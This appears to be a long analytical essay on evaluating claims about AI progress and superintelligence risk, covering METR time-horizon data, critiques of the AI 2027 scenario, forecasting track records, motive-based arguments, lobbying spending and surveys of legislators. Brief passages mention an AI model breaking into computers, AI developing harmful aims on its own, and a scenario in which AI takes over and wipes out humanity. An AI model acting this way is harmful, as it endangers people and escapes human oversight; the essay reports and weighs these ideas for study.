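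*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's November 2026 update, which added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models did worse when the work required judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

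### From test tasks to real work

Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the chart is almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. The original tasks were scored automatically, involved no other people and rarely penalized mistakes, and the human comparison group was small and unrepresentative. METR concedes much of this, and found that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software.

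Records of work inside AI companies are a better test of the criticism. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on four- to eight-hour tasks. The rate also varied by type of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing certain kinds of code. This is a large improvement on real work, which Witkin's argument gives no reason to expect, but the success rates are well below what the chart suggests.

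In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam calculates that AI agents achieve 80 per cent success on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Projections that use the Epoch index to extend METR's chart give task lengths 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if it stayed constant, real work would lag the test by about 15 months on the fastest of METR's trends and by 2.7 years on the slowest. Naam argues that the gap is growing, in which case the delay would be longer. His figure for OpenAI includes his own adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, but he says the adjustment doesn't much affect his conclusions.

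Epoch AI also tried six models on its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two that lead its index. This is good evidence against the claim that a high score means AI can already do the job. It is weaker evidence about what models will be able to do next year, because failing to meet the standard doesn't show how close a model came.

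### AI 2027 as story and as forecast

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the non-profit AI Futures Project, is the most famous scenario to draw on METR's trend. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors imagine a company whose AI overtakes the best human programmers in March 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year. In one of its two endings, AI wipes out humanity.

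Many readers took the title of AI 2027 as a prediction. Its authors later explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their median dates were later. Suppose a forecaster gives superintelligence a 10 per cent chance of arriving before 2027, 20 per cent in 2027, 15 per cent in 2028, and 55 per cent later or never, with no later year getting as much as 20 per cent. Then 2027 is the most likely year, but the forecaster still thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that superintelligence will not arrive that year. Adding detail to a story also makes it more convincing but less likely to come true. If a story depends on ten independent steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of happening, there is only an 11 per cent chance that all ten will happen.

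To date the superhuman programmer, one of the authors' methods extended METR's trend to the horizon they thought such a system would need. They gave substantial weight to a version in which each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the total time for infinitely many doublings is:

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 45 months

Like the 1960 doomsday equation, this curve reaches infinity on a finite date. In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model. He found little support in theory or past data for the accelerating curve, and he showed that the forecast barely depended on the current horizon. This is because the sum is 45 months whether the first horizon is 15 minutes or 15 seconds, so new measurements of the horizon would hardly have changed the date.

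A respectable argument for some acceleration is that an AI that could do tasks of any length would have an infinite time horizon, so if such a system is possible, the doublings must speed up at some point. But this doesn't establish when or by how much. A researcher who co-wrote METR's original paper notes that changing a single parameter for this acceleration can move the arrival of an automated programmer in the AI Futures Project's model from 2028 to 2050.

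In early 2026 *AI 2027* graded its own predictions for the previous year. It found that most of the qualitative ones were on schedule, but that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. At that rate, the predicted 23 months from publication to a superhuman programmer would become 35, which moves the date to about March 2028. The extra year is of little help to a government that needs several years to prepare.

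Readers had been checking the scenario since the summer of 2025. In the forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (2025), one commenter noted that GPT-5 had an 80 per cent horizon of 25 minutes, while the accelerating curve required four hours by the end of the year. He could not see how any model would get there in time. He was right about 2025, but on the version of METR's chart that Naam reproduces, Claude Mythos Preview reached four hours in early 2026, a few months later than the curve required.

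By November 2026 commentators still disagreed about the original scenario. Naam wrote that it overstates the length of real tasks AI can do by more than 100 times. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* described events as several months ahead of the scenario, citing a METR study of Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, but stressed that this figure was very uncertain.

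Both verdicts could be correct, because Naam writes about the length of tasks and Zvi about the pace of research. The METR study is also newer than Anthropic's September statement that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration. But outsiders can't check the study properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration.

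### "Exponentials always flatten"

Sceptics also take a shortcut when they argue that AI progress is about to flatten because every exponential eventually does. As with the ceilings that Pearl predicted for human population, we can know that growth must end without knowing when. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, held for more than 50 years, so yearly predictions of its immediate end would have been wrong dozens of times. A trend with a 10 per cent chance of ending in any year has a 59 per cent chance of lasting another five.

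To repair the argument, a sceptic would have to name a limit, such as electricity or training data, and show that it is close. METR saw no evidence at Anthropic of a major obstacle in the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in that finding. METR has seen no slowdown, so it doesn't fit a logistic curve to its own chart.

Several people have announced a plateau too early. In March 2022, a year before GPT-4 was released, Marcus published the essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". He says it was about the limits of pure scaling, meaning larger models and more data, and that recent gains owe much to added tools such as code interpreters. He may be right about the cause, but software that improves through added tools has still improved, so a minister who had read the title as a forecast of AI's abilities would have been badly misled.

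GPT-5's cool reception in August 2025 led to similar claims, including from officials, because people had expected a leap and mistook ordinary progress for a halt. On METR's revised figures, GPT-5's time horizon was 214 minutes, against 121 for o3, which OpenAI had released less than four months earlier. That is a doubling time of about 137 days, close to the trend since 2023.

### "They were wrong before"

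Another common dismissal is that people have predicted human-level AI for decades and have always been wrong. In *What Happens When 'Superintelligence' Doesn't Appear in a Few Months?*, Donovan (2025) compares the promises about superintelligence to those about fusion energy, which he has long supported. He writes that promoters of both say the breakthrough is one round of investment away and pass over the hardest engineering problems.

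The record of failed AI predictions is a good reason to distrust confident dates, but not to expect that the event won't happen, because every prediction of a first occurrence fails until one succeeds. Inventors had promised powered flight for decades before anyone achieved it. A new prediction should be judged by whether it has the same fault as the old ones. Today's forecasters have a decade of measurements that Herbert Simon lacked in 1960, although they may still be measuring the wrong thing.

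Forecasts of slow progress have also been wrong. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict results on MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best model then scored about 7 per cent. They expected the best score to reach about 13 per cent by June 2022 and about 50 per cent by June 2025. A Google model reached 50 per cent in June 2022.

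In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record on other questions, put the chance at 2.3 per cent, and experts in the field put it at 8.6 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. In 2026, the institute concluded from recent benchmark results that the median expert on its current panel was substantially underestimating progress.

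Even people who worry about rapid AI progress can underestimate it. Zvi reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 this year. METR's central estimate for Anthropic was much higher, though the bottom of its range was 1.3.

These failures do not justify moving every forecast earlier. Most of them concern tests with clear answers, on which AI has improved fastest, and forecasts of broader achievements have often moved later. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the community's predicted date for the first "weakly general" AI was around 2026 in the months after GPT-4's release, but by July 2026 it had moved to August 2028.

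Sceptics can fairly cite this as a sign of earlier over-optimism. But the question requires a single system to pass several tests, including a strict Turing test and the 1980s video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, so the date depends partly on whether anyone runs them.

### Moving the goalposts

People move the goalposts when they change the standard after seeing the results. A sceptic might say in 2021 that solving competition mathematics would show real reasoning, and in 2025 that it shows only pattern matching. An enthusiast might promise a machine that can do any job, and then announce AGI when a model passes a set of exams.

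Changing a standard can also be legitimate. Researchers may learn that a test measured something narrower than they thought, as they did with chess. Marcus isn't moving the goalposts by demanding higher reliability if he asked for it before the results came in. One safeguard is to write down beforehand what a pass or a failure would show. A critic who would have counted a failure against AI can't then treat a pass as meaningless, unless he finds a fault in the test that he would also have accepted as an excuse for failure.

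### Why compounding is hard to judge

Some of the underestimation may come from exponential growth bias, people's tendency to underestimate compounding. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria told people that an index of air pollution had been 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in five successive years, and asked what it would be five years later. The index was growing about 2.7-fold each year, and at that rate it would reach about 22,000. Roughly two-thirds of the participants estimated less than a tenth of that.

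In an experiment published in 2020, Martin Schonger and Daniela Sele of ETH Zurich told participants about a country with 974 cases of a disease, growing by 26 per cent a day, and safety measures that would cut the growth to 9 per cent. Participants estimated how many cases the measures would prevent in 30 days. Cases would reach about a million without the measures and about 13,000 with them, so the correct answer was nearly a million. The median answer was about 8,600.

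Other participants were shown the same growth as doubling times of three and eight days, and their errors were smaller. When Schonger and Sele asked instead how long the measures would delay the country reaching a million cases, the median answer, about 50 days, was correct. This suggests that officials would understand a projection of AI progress better if it gave doubling times and dates.

Both experiments assume continued growth and test whether people can work out the result, so they can't show that any real trend will continue. A legislator who gives a low figure for AI in 2028 may be bad at calculating compound growth, or may have a good reason to expect a slowdown. An adviser can find out which by asking the legislator what the figure would be if the trend continued.

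### What a defensible forecast states

A forecast that others can check needs a mechanism, a range, the conditions it depends on, and a result that would count against it. One for METR's measure might read:

- **Mechanism:** Developers can keep adding computing power and reinforcement learning, and AI increasingly helps with the research.
- **Range:** There is an 80 per cent chance that in November 2027 the best public model will have a 50 per cent horizon of between 70 and 1,600 hours on self-contained software tasks.
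- **Conditions:** No government or company stops the training of the largest models, and METR can build and time tasks that are long enough.
- **Refutation:** A reliable measurement below 35 hours in May 2027 would show that progress had fallen behind even the slow trend.

The 80 per cent figure is a judgement, because there is no formula for the chance that the trend will break. The forecast also doesn't cover medicine, diplomacy or the control of AI, and extending it to those fields would require a separate argument.

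Sceptics should also make specific forecasts and say what would prove them wrong. A sceptic might predict that the horizon will stay below 70 hours because developers will run short of tasks that software can score automatically, and agree that a reliable measurement of 150 hours would disprove this. A government could then pay to create the long tasks and time people doing them, which is needed to tell which forecast is right. It could also decide now what it would do if the horizon reached 35 hours or 150 hours, before there are results that either side might try to explain away.

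## Judging a claim by who makes it

Testing a forecast takes months, so people often judge it by its source instead. Their argument usually goes like this:

1. This claim comes from novelists, salesmen, zealots or lobbyists.
2. Such people are unreliable.
3. Therefore the claim is false.

Step 2 may be true, but unreliable people also say true things. Step 3 follows only if they are wrong nearly every time, and hardly anyone is wrong that often.

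Who makes a claim matters when the claim is testimony, such as an engineer's account of an unreleased model. Readers have to take the engineer's word for it, so they need to know who she is and what she stands to gain. They don't need to know who wrote an argument if they can check its premises.

### "It comes from science fiction"

The genetic fallacy is accepting or rejecting a claim because of where it came from. *AI and the Singularity*, a collection of scholarly essays (Logan and Braga, 2020), reprints a list of machine learning advice by Daniel Tunkelang. He remarks that a surprising number of people get their ideas about AI from films, and concludes that readers "can stop worrying about SkyNet and 'superintelligence'".

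Films may well explain why some people worry, but they have no bearing on what machines will be able to do. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, which the physicist Leo Szilard read before he worked out how a nuclear chain reaction might be possible.

The origin of a belief does matter to the person who holds it. A voter who fears AI only because of *Terminator* has no evidence for her fear, and should go back to what she thought before she saw the film.

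TechCentral.ie's *AI doom threats obscure the reality of our hacky computer systems* makes fun of politicians who lie awake thinking about half-remembered science fiction. But it concedes that having extreme worries is no sign of being wrong, and it argues that language models cannot decide to wipe out humanity because they have no mind, memory or model of the world. One can reply that a system may not need a mind to do serious damage, but this is at least a disagreement about machines rather than about the people who worry about them.

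People who fear superintelligence also judge ideas by who else holds them. Yampolskiy (2021) writes in *AI Risk Skepticism* that people who doubt one area of science, such as evolution, are more likely to doubt the risks of AI. Even if that is true, it is not evidence that the risks are real.

### Yampolskiy's list of objections

Yampolskiy's paper surveys the reasons people give for not worrying about AI. He lists 35 and sorts them into six groups: priorities, technical objections, objections to safety research, ethics, bias and miscellaneous. The reasons include the claims that superintelligence is centuries away, that people could always turn it off, that a machine without a body can't hurt anyone, and that humanity ought to make way for smarter beings.

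Most of these are real arguments, and some are good. He also collects insults, such as "crypto-religious", "technophobic", "paranoid" and "nerd Apocalypse". The insults are about the people who worry rather than about AI, so they give the other side no argument to answer.

Yampolskiy is less careful when he judges the sceptics. He discounts psychologists and web developers as non-experts, and most AI researchers as the wrong experts because they don't specialise in safety. Yet when critics complain that many safety researchers don't write code, he replies that people can understand the danger of biological weapons without working in a laboratory. Treating training in safety as relevant and coding as irrelevant would reconcile these positions, but it assumes that the safety field has sound methods, which is part of what the sceptics doubt.

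He applies a double standard to majorities too. When sceptics say that most AI researchers are unworried, he answers that truth isn't decided by vote. But he defines denial of AI risk as doubt that contradicts "the scientific consensus", by which he mostly means the consensus of AI safety researchers. People who think the risk is negligible rarely become safety researchers, just as people who think AI is hopeless rarely become AI researchers, so majority opinion in either group partly reflects who chose to join it.

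### A religion for engineers

The web developer Maciej Cegłowski used the phrase "Nerd Apocalypse" in a 2016 talk, published on Idle Words as *Superintelligence*. He also sets out the premises of the case for superintelligence one by one, and says that how far a mind could surpass ours is an empirical question nobody knows how to answer. The comparison with religion is a separate, sociological claim that people believe in superintelligence for the kinds of reasons that lead people to join a faith.

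The best evidence for the comparison with religion is in what believers write. Many of them describe a being of enormous power that will arrive around a certain date and then either end disease and ageing or destroy everyone. Yampolskiy argues that even the tiniest probability of superintelligence counts against scepticism once it is multiplied by "the infinite value of the Universe". This closely resembles Pascal's wager, the argument that any chance of an infinite reward makes it worth believing in God. As a missionary might say of the Bible, he also says that a sharp mind can hardly study the best literature on AI risk and remain unconvinced.

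Some evidence also counts against the comparison with religion. *AI 2027* graded its own predictions and published the errors, which religious prophets seldom do. A resemblance between texts also doesn't establish why anyone believes them. A sociologist could test this by asking engineers for their estimates repeatedly over several years. If the estimates hardly changed after surprising test results but changed a lot when people joined or left a circle of friends, the comparison would look much stronger.

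Even then, the technical question would remain open. Johannes Kepler looked for mathematical laws in the heavens because he believed God had put them there, and his laws of planetary motion still work. The other side's views can also be explained psychologically. Yampolskiy quotes Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophes, as suggesting that people may reject the idea of superintelligence because it threatens their sense of self-worth. Perhaps both explanations are correct, but neither is evidence about what machines can do.

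### "They say it to sell" and "they are paid to doubt"

Richard Seymour argues in *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026) that insiders who warn of extinction are really saying that their own work is supremely important and needs unprecedented investment. Serazio makes a similar case in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026).

NDTV Profit's *'A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make'* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Andrew Ng gave a fuller version in New Delhi in October 2026. He listed three motives for making frightening claims: gaining publicity, convincing investors that the technology must be powerful, and helping to persuade governments to block free models that compete with expensive ones.

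Yampolskiy makes the opposite accusation. He writes that AI researchers and executives find it very hard to accept that their products may be unsafe, because their careers, reputations and stock options depend on unobstructed development. He compares them to tobacco companies that assured the public cigarettes were harmless.

The two accusations are partly about the same people. If owning shares gives an executive as much reason to deny the danger as to exaggerate it, then his owning them is very little evidence about whether the danger exists.

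Ng has interests of his own, since he founded one company that teaches people about AI and co-founded another, but that is no reason to think he is wrong. He also argues, without relying on anyone's motives, that engineers made aeroplanes safe by repeatedly finding and fixing faults, and are now doing the same with AI. Engineers learned a great deal about aircraft safety from crashes, so the argument depends mainly on whether people would survive AI's worst faults for long enough to fix them.

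### How much a motive should count

A speaker's interests can't make a valid argument invalid, but they do change how much weight his word deserves. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a company's next model could cause a catastrophe, and then an executive says that it could. Let *p* be her starting estimate, *a* the chance that he would say this if it were true, and *b* the chance that he would say it if it were false. Her new estimate should be:

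*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

If a statement has a 20 per cent chance of being true before we consider who makes it, a speaker who gains from it might make it 90 per cent of the time when it is true and 60 per cent when it is false. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is true, given that he made it, is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.48), or about 27 per cent. If the statement costs him money, he will make it less often in either case, perhaps 30 per cent of the time when it is true and 5 per cent when it is false. The probability is then 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.04), or 60 per cent.

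| The executive | Says it if true | Says it if false | Her new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would say it whatever the facts | 90% | 90% | 20% |
| Gains from saying it | 90% | 60% | 27% |
| Loses by saying it | 30% | 5% | 60% |
| Loses by saying it, but is often sincerely wrong | 30% | 20% | 27% |

The objection "they say it to sell" normally justifies no more than the top row. If the executive would have said the same thing whatever the facts, the legislator's estimate stays at 20 per cent. She should lower it only if he is more likely to make the claim when it is false than when it is true.

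The bottom row is a caution against trusting a claim because the speaker sacrificed something to make it. Someone who gives up a fortune to make a claim publicly almost certainly believes it, but may still be mistaken.

The number of people making a claim can also mislead. Three executives who each gain from the claim, and who reached their views independently, would raise the estimate from 20 to about 46 per cent. If the second and third are only repeating the first, the estimate should rise only to 27 per cent.

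### Do executives warn against their own interest?

Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* argues that the warnings are terrible marketing. They encourage politicians to call for hearings and pauses in data-centre construction when OpenAI and Anthropic need rapid growth to justify their valuations and sell shares to the public. In the NBC exit poll for the November 2026 American midterms, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

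But the warnings could have been meant as a sales pitch even if they failed as one. They could also attract investors who hear "powerful" and backfire with voters who hear "dangerous". Seymour points out that the warnings haven't hurt business so far. And Ng's third motive would remain even if the public were hostile, because a large company can afford to follow safety rules that would ruin a small competitor.

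The desire to sell AI products might explain why executives repeat warnings about superhuman machines, but it can't explain where the idea came from. Vinge gave such a warning in 1993, before companies had chatbots to promote.

How well an AI company's warning shows what the company believes depends largely on what the warning says. Saying "This technology could end the world" does the company little harm and makes its product sound powerful. Admitting that its own model broke into someone's computers, and that the company doesn't know how to prevent it happening again, is much more damaging. Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan have called for AI development to slow down, which is somewhere in between because a general slowdown would reduce their company's sales but could also protect its position if it were ahead. A company that stopped by itself while its rivals carried on would be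 giving much better evidence of what it believes.

Employees have different incentives. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accusing AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Big Technology notes that whistle-blowers can expect podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with campaign groups, and rightly adds that this doesn't invalidate their warnings.

The legislator might reasonably treat an executive's general warning like the 27 per cent case, and a specific, embarrassing admission more like the 60 per cent one.

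### Baum on doubt as a political tool

In a 2018 paper included in Logan and Braga's collection, Baum asks whether companies might one day promote scepticism about superintelligence to avoid regulation. He calls scepticism "politicized" when people express it in public for a purpose other than improving understanding.

His model is the tobacco industry, which in 1954 set up a research committee under a distinguished geneticist, C. C. Little, who believed that genetic weakness, not smoking, caused cancer. The committee promoted scientists whose views helped the industry, and major media presented the subject as a debate between two sides. The industry only had to keep the question looking unsettled, because governments were reluctant to regulate while scientists seemed to disagree. In 2006 a federal court ruled that the companies had conspired to deceive the public. By then other industries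 had used the same approach on acid rain and global warming.

Baum gave several reasons to expect something similar with AI:

- Some of the world's largest companies were developing it, and regulation might threaten their profits.
- There were already plenty of honest sceptics whom a campaign could quote, many with no ties to industry.
- The experts who know most about AI are often the people building it, as if tobacco growers had done the research on cancer.
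- Nobody can settle the question by experiment before a superintelligence exists. Climate science at least rests on fairly simple physics.
- Some of the companies run the platforms where people get their news.

He also gave reasons to doubt it. In 2018 the sceptics were not paying for advertising, and most of the debate was polite and scholarly. Of 45 projects working on AGI, only two dismissed concern about the risks. The founders of Facebook and Google's parent company held enough votes to resist pressure from shareholders. And a company might prefer to express concern about superintelligence to look responsible, as oil companies do when they advertise their concern for the environment.

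Baum didn't claim that the sceptics were wrong. He even allowed that politicised scepticism might do some good if it prevented harmful regulation.

### The campaigns of 2025 and 2026

Baum didn't find large advertising budgets in 2018, but both sides now have them. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that wants light federal regulation, started in August 2025 with money from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investor Marc Andreessen. Public First started some months later to oppose it. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Amodei gave Public First $1 million and that Anthropic gave millions to an associated non-profit, on condition that none of it was spent on elections.

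According to NDTV Profit, Public First spent more than $63 million on the midterms by its own count, and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million. Sledge found that the two networks together spent $21.3 million over the candidacy of Alex Bores, who had designed New York's AI law, in a single primary in the state, which he lost. Nationally, Public First backed 17 congressional candidates, of whom 10 won, and Leading the Future backed 48, of whom 41 won. Leading the Future's record looks better partly because many of its candidates were in safe seats.

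This is organised money against regulation, as Baum feared, but most of it has not been spent on promoting doubt about superintelligence. Build American AI, a non-profit offshoot of Leading the Future that doesn't have to name its donors, first ran advertisements for federal rather than state rules (Axios, *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda*, 2025). By August 2026 it had about $50 million and was defending data centres in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin (Axios, *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states*, 2026). It has also reportedly paid social media influencers to present Chinese AI as a threat (IBTimes UK, *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*).

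The closest match to Baum's prediction is a campaign of ridicule. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* identified more than 80 influencers who had "likely" been paid to promote a series of articles, some of which attacked "AI doomers". One post was labeled as an advertisement and named Build American AI. *A Pro-AI Super PAC's Secret Meme Sockpuppets*, by Lorenz and Johnston, links the same network to an anonymous account called "Doomers are dumb". Model Republic belongs to the Midas Project, a group that campaigns about AI companies, so its claim about the payments needs confirming. Even if it is confirmed, joking about doomers is very different from setting up a research committee led by a famous geneticist. A company raising money to build very advanced AI can hardly tell the public that such AI is impossible, although it could still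 say that the danger is imaginary.

How advocates of restriction present themselves also deserves scrutiny. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* criticised Build American AI for describing a mailing list it had built mostly through paid advertising as a grassroots movement. It added that the non-profit arm of Public First, which favours restriction, says it is fighting "Big Tech", although the arm's only disclosed donor, Anthropic, was a technology company worth $380 billion.

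Suspicion can also go too far. Some people dismissed a viral warning about AI as the work of a paid campaign. The newsletter Obsolete replied that no fake campaign can get more than 100 million views in a day, and that if one could, the AI industry would be more popular.

Baum had wondered whether AI companies might fund campaigns that their staff opposed. After the Bores race, OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future, though he had given the group the same amount earlier in the year.

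### Nobel laureates and divided experts

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic said in September 2026 that AI had a greater than 10 per cent chance of killing everyone within a decade. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, told the BBC's *Newsnight* that this was "not unreasonable". The presenter could only reply "Wow. Oh my god", according to Philip Ball in Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*.

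Ball complains that journalists assume the people who make the technology must know best, and he has a point. The European Commission has also relied on chief executives for its view of how soon AI will match people. Hinton knows far more than most of us about how neural networks learn, so his opinion of what they might become able to do is good evidence. But nobody has a track record in forecasting human extinction. Prizes cannot settle the question either, because Hinton shared computing's highest award with Yann LeCun, who disagrees with him and thinks machines will not want power unless someone builds that desire into them.

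Coxon had worked with AI's developers, and in a post that Prospect quotes, he wrote that they sincerely think AI might wipe out humanity before the decade is over. His testimony is strong evidence that some of them believe this, but much weaker evidence that they are right. Ball calls Coxon a junior researcher and a foot soldier, but a person's low rank is no better a guide than fame to whether a claim is true.

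When experts disagree, some people conclude that the subject can be ignored. The tobacco industry depended on this inference, which treats an unknown risk as if it were zero. Suppose a minister trusts two groups of experts equally, and one puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 per cent and the other at 20. Her own estimate should be about 10 per cent, which is too high to ignore. Big Technology calls the risk "completely unquantifiable" and the experts' percentages guesswork, but also says it would be unwise to discount their fears completely. Both statements can be true, because a risk may be large even if nobody can calculate it.

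The minister would learn more by asking the experts which premise they disagree about. Hinton thinks an AI system could develop harmful aims by itself while pursuing the goals people gave it. LeCun thinks engineers would have to be extremely careless to let this happen. Researchers can investigate part of that disagreement by giving existing systems harmless goals and watching what else they try to do.

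## What experiments and surveys show about policymakers

A bad argument changes policy only if a policymaker comes across it (exposure), accepts its conclusion because of it (belief), and then does something she would not otherwise have done (decision). Most studies test only one of these steps.

An argument affects fewer legislators at each step between reading it and voting. Suppose an advocate sends a faulty argument to 1,000 legislators in several states, 300 read it, 60 of those change their minds, and 6 of the 60 vote differently. A study of readership would find a large effect, and a study of votes would find a tiny one. Both would be accurate, and six votes could still decide a close bill.

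In the ideal experiment, researchers would randomly assign legislators to receive a faulty argument, a sound argument for the same conclusion, or no argument. They would then ask what the legislators believed and record how they voted. If the faulty argument changed as many votes as the sound one, there would be good reason to worry. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment on superintelligence, so the evidence has to come from studies of other subjects, of the general public, or of a single step between hearing an argument and voting.

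### Getting an office's attention

In late 2021, for *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (2023), Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email about 7,300 US state legislative offices, each randomly assigned one of six versions of the email. Some versions told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error, or the growing competition between the United States and China. Others offered expert information with a fact sheet. The control version gave only background on the think tank and a link to its website. The emails also differed in whether they stressed economic and geopolitical competition or social and ethical consequences.

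The researchers counted clicks on the links, and registration and attendance at a webinar for legislators that December. Compared with the control emails, expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent and stories raised it by 34 per cent. These increases are relative, so if 10 in 100 offices had responded to the control emails, about 13 in 100 would have responded to either of the other kinds. Schiff and Schiff conclude that stories did as well as expert information, not better. Emails that emphasised ethics worked as well as those that emphasised economics. They add that offices responded more in legislatures with more staff and resources, and in states that had not yet passed laws on AI.

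The experiment measured only whether offices clicked on a link, which doesn't prove that legislators fall for stories. An aide may click out of curiosity or because she disagrees. The emails also went out a year before ChatGPT appeared, when most offices had heard much less about AI. Most importantly, the stories weren't fallacies. Williams's arrest really happened, and one true case can be a sensible way to introduce a problem. A misleading story might have attracted as many clicks, but the experiment didn't test one.

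### Changing what a legislator does

Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, tested whether lobbying changes legislators' public support for a policy. In four experiments between 2016 and 2018, three real lobbyists gave policy research to randomly chosen legislators in two states. The first experiment measured whether legislators cosponsored bills on veterans' affairs, and the others measured whether they tweeted support for spending on higher education. None found a significant effect. In the first three, the lobbied legislators were 1 to 3 percentage points less supportive than the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the fourth, nobody in either group tweeted such support.

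The same research increased support when someone else delivered it. In the first experiment, legislators briefed by a staff member of the legislature's Veterans' Caucus supported the bills over 10 percentage points more often than the control group. By chance, the staffer had been given a more popular mix of bills, and adjusting for this reduced the gap to about 4 points. Zelizer had found a similar effect a year earlier, when he briefed about 75 legislators himself on behalf of a caucus, as he describes in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise*.

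Camp and colleagues review two other experiments in which expertise alone did not reliably change behaviour. In one, phone calls from an interest group failed to win support for its bill, though calls from constituents may have helped. In the other, lobbyists changed legislators' positions by taking their aides to dinner, but not by making the same case in the capitol building.

These studies test decisions better than the email experiment does, although cosponsoring a bill is easier than passing one. They used accurate information about ordinary subjects, but if their results carry over to AI, a lobbyist with a bad argument about superintelligence would probably have no more success than one with a good argument. A mistake in a briefing from a trusted staff member could do more damage than one in an advertisement, because legislators are less likely to be on guard against it.

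Legislators can also pass a bill without settling the argument that prompted it. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, describes a 2019 Idaho bill on software that assesses the risk of releasing defendants before trial. The bill's supporters first warned that the software could be racially biased. An opponent replied that this was "a theoretical potential problem" and that the existing bail system was unfair in practice. The sponsor then stressed transparency instead, and legislators removed a requirement to show that the software was free of bias. The amended bill passed with support from both parties, although they had never agreed about whether the software was biased. The vote therefore doesn't show that the original argument had persuaded everyone.

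### What policymakers believe about superintelligence

The email campaign led to a survey that 129 state legislators in 44 states answered in late 2021 and early 2022. Jacobson and colleagues found that 65 per cent thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait. When asked whether AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern or would be fairly easy to address, 73 per cent chose major concern. Legislators from both parties ranked academics second among seven groups to listen to on ethical and social questions, but Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did.

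Only about 2 per cent of the legislators who received the survey answered it. If the 129 respondents were a random sample, the figure of 65 per cent would have a margin of error of about 8 points. But they chose to answer a survey on AI, and no formula gives the error that this self-selection causes. The questions were also about regulating AI in general, so a legislator worried about biased hiring software and one worried about extinction could have given identical answers.

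Other early surveys don't suggest that superintelligence was officials' main concern. According to *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), which covers surveys from 2022 and 2023, local policymakers expected more surveillance, misinformation and political polarisation, and many felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) found that 44 per cent of British MPs were optimistic about AI, but only 23 per cent felt they understood what it meant for citizens and society.

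Recent surveys ask about catastrophe more directly, but few of the people who answer them are legislators. Povaddo's *The Tipping Point Is Here* (2026), a press release about the pollster's own survey, reports that 41 per cent of American policy experts and 29 per cent of European ones said AI poses an existential threat to humanity. The 301 respondents included lawmakers, staff, advocates and analysts. The figures don't show how likely respondents think extinction is, since someone might call AI an existential threat whether they put the chance at 1 per cent or 50.

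The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports a survey of 111 national security professionals, of whom 17 per cent, or about 19 people, had worked in or for Congress. Most respondents put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate to keep pursuing global leadership in AI. Most also expected AGI-like systems within a few years and superintelligence soon afterwards. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, supported the survey.

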